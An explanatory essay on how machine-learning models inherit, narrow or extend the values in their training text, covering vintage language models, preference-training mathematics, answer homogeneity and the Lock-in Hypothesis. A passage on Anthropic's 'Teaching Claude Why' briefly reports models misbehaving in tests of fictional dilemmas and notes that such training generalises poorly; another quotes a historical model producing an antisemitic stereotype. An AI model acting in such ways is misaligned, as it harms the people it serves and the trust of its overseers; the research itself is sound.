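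A related worry is that people given loans or university places on the basis of a counterfactually fair score may go on to fail. Silva considers a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers. The score gives less weight to that prejudice, but the customers are still prejudiced, so the owner may end up in debt. Silva replies that an owner with a higher risk of failure may still succeed, and that a lender can use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. Governments or charities could also cover part of the loss, and universities could help struggling students move to another course. This is a reasonable answer where such support exists. Without it, a borrower who fails is left worse off by the lender's fairer score, as in the lending model of Liu and colleagues.

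### Who chooses the goal

Decision counterfactuals can show that a past outcome was avoidable, but not what to do about it. Suppose an employment service has one training place, which would lower one jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 70% or another's from 50% to 30%. The service would choose the second jobseeker if it wanted the fewest people unemployed, but the first if it prioritized the worst-off. Zezulka and Genin consider it an advantage that people with either goal can use the same four risk estimates. If a model had instead learned to recommend one person according to a goal fixed in advance, officials with another goal could not see what would be lost in a compromise.

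Training on group counterfactuals builds in the goal that race or sex must not affect the prediction through any causal path the developer has ruled out. This lets a model depart from past patterns it would otherwise copy, even if the records are accurate and every decision in them was the same. The developer has to defend that goal to the people it affects and say whether the prediction will be used to ration a reward or a form of help.

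Decision counterfactuals are more limited because they can compare only options that someone has already tried. The Swiss records can help a service reallocate places on courses that existed in 2003, but they contain no evidence about a programme that nobody had run.

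## Language models and the values in their training text

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. This training usually minimizes log loss, which pushes the model to give every continuation the probability it had in those documents. The model therefore preserves a mix of facts, styles and opinions, weighted by how often people wrote them down.

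That weighting can differ a lot from the share of people who held each view. Suppose 900 people in a town support a new railway and 100 oppose it. If each supporter writes one letter to the newspaper and each opponent writes ten, 53% of the letters oppose the railway, and a model trained on them will make opposition look like the majority view. People who cannot write leave no letters. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the missing records are opinions.

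The model's probabilities also depend on context. If a page starts like a suffragist pamphlet, the most likely continuation is an argument for women's right to vote, even if most of the training text opposed it. A language model therefore preserves past disagreements as well as majority views, and the prompt affects which views appear.

### Models trained only on old text

The values a commercial model has absorbed are hard to notice because it learned mostly from recent text and its users share many of the same assumptions. Some researchers have therefore trained models only on text from before a cutoff date. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe one such family, Ranke-4B, in *History LLMs*. They argue that no prompt can remove a modern model's knowledge of later events, and that models with a strict cutoff reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably. In *How to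 deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) credit the team with the first chatbot whose knowledge ends before the First World War.

The account of Ranke-4B gives no figures for this, but researchers have tested similar models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model called talkie on English text from before 1931 and measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in their model, whereas the probabilities a modern model assigned stayed roughly flat across three centuries.

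The talkie team also trained a twin model with the same design on modern web text, so comparing the two can isolate the effect of the training text. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both models on questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. In one kind of question, a model had to give the highest probability to the words missing from a passage, rather than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The model trained on old text was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin.

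Models trained on historical text can pick up its prejudices along with its style. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented figures. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, it produced a birth notice. These few samples can't show how often such prejudice appears, but like the suffragist example, they suggest that the models learned which opinions went with which kinds of text.

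An experiment with 240 people gives indirect evidence about talkie's values. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked participants to predict how a model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Half worked with talkie and half with GPT-5.5. Before and after the task, all participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. However, participants knew which kind of model they had, and the two models also differed in style and ability.

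Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie as a person from 1930. Surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected people, and digitisation adds further selection. Almost 98% of the text that Luo and colleagues used came from books in Harvard Library's collections. We also can't infer from a cutoff date which year a model represents. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, when asked for the current American president, sometimes named Herbert Hoover and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. The model learned from text that covers many decades.

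It is also hard to keep later material out of a collection of old text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War from later text that their filters missed. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values could leak in too, and would be harder to detect than a wrong date.

### How preference training changes the mix

A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In preference training, people or other models judge its answers, and the model learns to give more answers like the ones they favour. This training moved even talkie away from its period. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model as the judge, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists after the training.

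A common version of preference training gives each answer y a reward r(y) and penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities p(y). It looks for the new probabilities q(y) that maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

q(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity being maximised equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of q from this solution, and a KL divergence is never negative, so no other choice does better.

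Such training can move a model far from the past distribution. Suppose 20% of web replies to some question are insulting, and the reward for an insulting reply is 5β lower than for a polite one. The odds of an insulting reply then fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which reduces the share of insulting replies to roughly 0.2%.

It can also narrow the mix where raters have no reason to prefer one answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They formalise the bias and report finding it in datasets of human preferences. To see the effect, suppose that raters find three answers equally useful but add α log p(y) to the reward of each, so that more probable text scores higher. Substituting this into the solution gives

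q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β).

If the answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the new shares are 78%, 17% and 5%. The most common answer has gained share even though nobody thought it was better.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributes the loss to preference training and finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, preserves variety. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness drew only one kind of answer. Some of that uniformity is appropriate, since many factual questions have only one right answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that variety shrinks at every stage of later training, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from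 Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem to training models to follow instructions.

As the title of that last paper suggests, a model's answers can become less varied without the model losing the underlying information. A model may correctly report that 60% of people prefer tea and 40% coffee, yet choose tea almost every time when a researcher asks it to answer as a random person. Always giving the most likely answer causes a similar exaggeration, but here training has built the exaggeration into the probabilities, so drawing answers at random no longer corrects it.

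*Verbalized Sampling* proposes using what the model can describe by asking it for several answers, with their probabilities, in a single request. In a comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse.

Narrowing matters more for moral judgements than for drinks. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations. The models underestimated how much these norms vary between cultures and partly misrepresented the variation. Most of the people surveyed were students, so the survey may also misjudge how much whole societies differ.

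### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether switching models helps when one model's answers are too uniform. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100, and gathered 50 answers to each from every model. They then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these lists to score how similar the answers were, with identical texts scoring 1.

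In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group were about a weaver.

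Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores mean little without a good comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher because they share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the unrelated answers a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The excess is therefore real, but much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

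The critique also re-examined the metaphors. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. Of the new answers from 15 more recent models, 80% mentioned a river. The answers were strongly concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives.

Neither study shows whether the models narrowed the range of past human writing here or only reproduced it. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and perhaps most people would do the same today. If 80% of people would write about a river, the newer models match them, but if only 30% would, the models have exaggerated a common habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but did not use them as a baseline, because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

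Prompts can recover some of the variety. When the researchers told models to act as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Jiang and colleagues accept that such methods help but want training to preserve variety by default, since most users will never write a special prompt. A company could add such a prompt for them, though the critique includes no test of whether the new answers were good.

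### The Lock-in Hypothesis

People who read the output of current models also supply the text and preference ratings used to train later ones. In model collapse, models degrade by learning from one another's text. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop that also involves people's beliefs. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them with apparent authority, which makes the users more confident in those opinions, and the model then learns from them again. The paper defines lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and staying so.

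Their mathematical model has N − 1 users and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement of it. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and broadcasts the result, to which users give a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Users mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

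Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much confidence returns to users after passing through the AI. If every user holds one unit of confidence, the AI gains (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each user then gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. With 100 users (N = 101) and both weights at 0.09, each user gets back 0.81 units, so recycled confidence fades and new measurements correct early errors. With both weights at 0.11, each user gets back 1.21 units. Old confidence then grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate, so the group's early beliefs outweigh everything it learns later. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1 and almost surely do not if it is greater.

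The threshold looks easy to cross with millions of users, but the researchers acknowledge that the weights may shrink as the group grows. If the AI simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. The result also assumes that users never realise where the AI's opinions come from and never talk to one another. Finally, the proof concerns a quantity that people can measure, so it applies less well to moral questions, where there may be no measurements to outweigh.

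The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that could see and summarise all their opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their views, with instructions on how much to trust it. Opinions on all four topics ended up bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals. The group began divided on it, with an average near the middle of the scale, and moved to about 0.9.

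The simulated group lost its original mix of opinions, moved to a new position and stayed there. A feedback loop may therefore lock in a view that few people held at the start. However, the agents received no new evidence from outside, and real people do not change their political views on instruction.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them usually belonged to distant branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

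Diversity on these subjects fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version, because most other influences change gradually. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. An analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for who they were and when they wrote, found lower diversity after switches in all six variations, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

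Because of these mixed results, Qiu and colleagues describe their hypothesis as partially supported. They do not know why diversity dropped at the switches, and they warn that their method could lead them to mistake other events for an effect of the new version. The measure also tests the hypothesis only indirectly. It tracks the subjects people raise with a chatbot, and someone who asks about fewer moral questions has not necessarily changed their mind about any of them. A new version that is better at certain tasks could also change what people use it for. The researchers suggest randomised trials, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

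### Extrapolating moral change

Models may freeze the values of their time, and ProgressGym, a 2024 project also led by Qiu, proposes teaching them how values change. It uses nine centuries of text to train models that represent successive periods, and sets three tasks for alignment methods: keeping up with changing values, predicting the next change, and managing the influence that people and AI systems have on each other. One of its simplest methods extrapolates the past trend, much as developers have tried to extrapolate a model's parameters to cope with distribution shift.

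A model that extrapolates predicts change, but only in the direction its data were already moving, and the direction of moral change has varied through history. The southern American states extended racial segregation for decades after the 1870s, so a forecast that continued that trend in 1900 would have predicted more segregation.

Nine centuries also give only eight changes from one century to the next, and the written record changed along with the values as more people learned to write and publish. A shift in the text may reflect new groups entering the record, even if nobody changed their mind. Knowing that views are changing is useful, especially as a warning against treating present views as final, but the trend can't show whether the next change would be progress.

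### Values that developers choose

Developers already train models towards values that differ from the average of the training text. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The training text contains all of these ideas, but it also contains fraud, cruelty and flattery. Counting words would not have singled out the five values, so someone had to choose them, as with a fairness constraint.

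Choosing values for a model is easier than getting the model to apply them everywhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the training and test situations were quite different. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

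In situations the training didn't cover, a model presumably relies on patterns it learned earlier, from the text or from raters. A list of chosen values is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a situation its developers did not foresee.

### New results from old text

A model trained on past text can do more than repeat it. In a small demonstration, Levine and colleagues showed talkie some short programs in Python, a language invented decades after the model's training cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better.

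Current systems have gone much further. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve, and computer scientists assumed it in proving many results. A model that only repeated their papers would have repeated the assumption. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input.

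A model can combine familiar steps in an order that nobody has written down. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the model finds each of them half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts, even if the proof appears nowhere in its training text. Training for prediction alone does not push that rate up, because the loss depends on matching the text, which may contain nine hundred failed approaches for every good one.

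Reinforcement learning against a checkable goal does raise a model's success rate. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The formula for preference training applies too, with a reward of 1 for a proof that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. If β is 0.1, the odds of success grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a success rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 96 in 100. The reward no longer depends on how often people wrote such proofs or whether a rater finds them familiar.

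The method can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. A solution with a probability of zero stays at zero, and one that the model would produce once in a billion tries may never turn up. Losing variety therefore limits what the model can learn. *PRISM* (2026) explains that once a model's attempts are all versions of the same solution, there is nothing new to reward and improvement stalls.

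Training a model by reward requires a way to check its answers. A program can verify a proof or run a piece of code, but no program can establish that a new moral view is better than the old one. Developers can reward a model for agreeing with raters or with a written list of values, but then they must settle the moral question beforehand. A model could therefore overturn a long-held assumption in mathematics while its moral judgements stay close to those found in its training text or held by its raters and developers.
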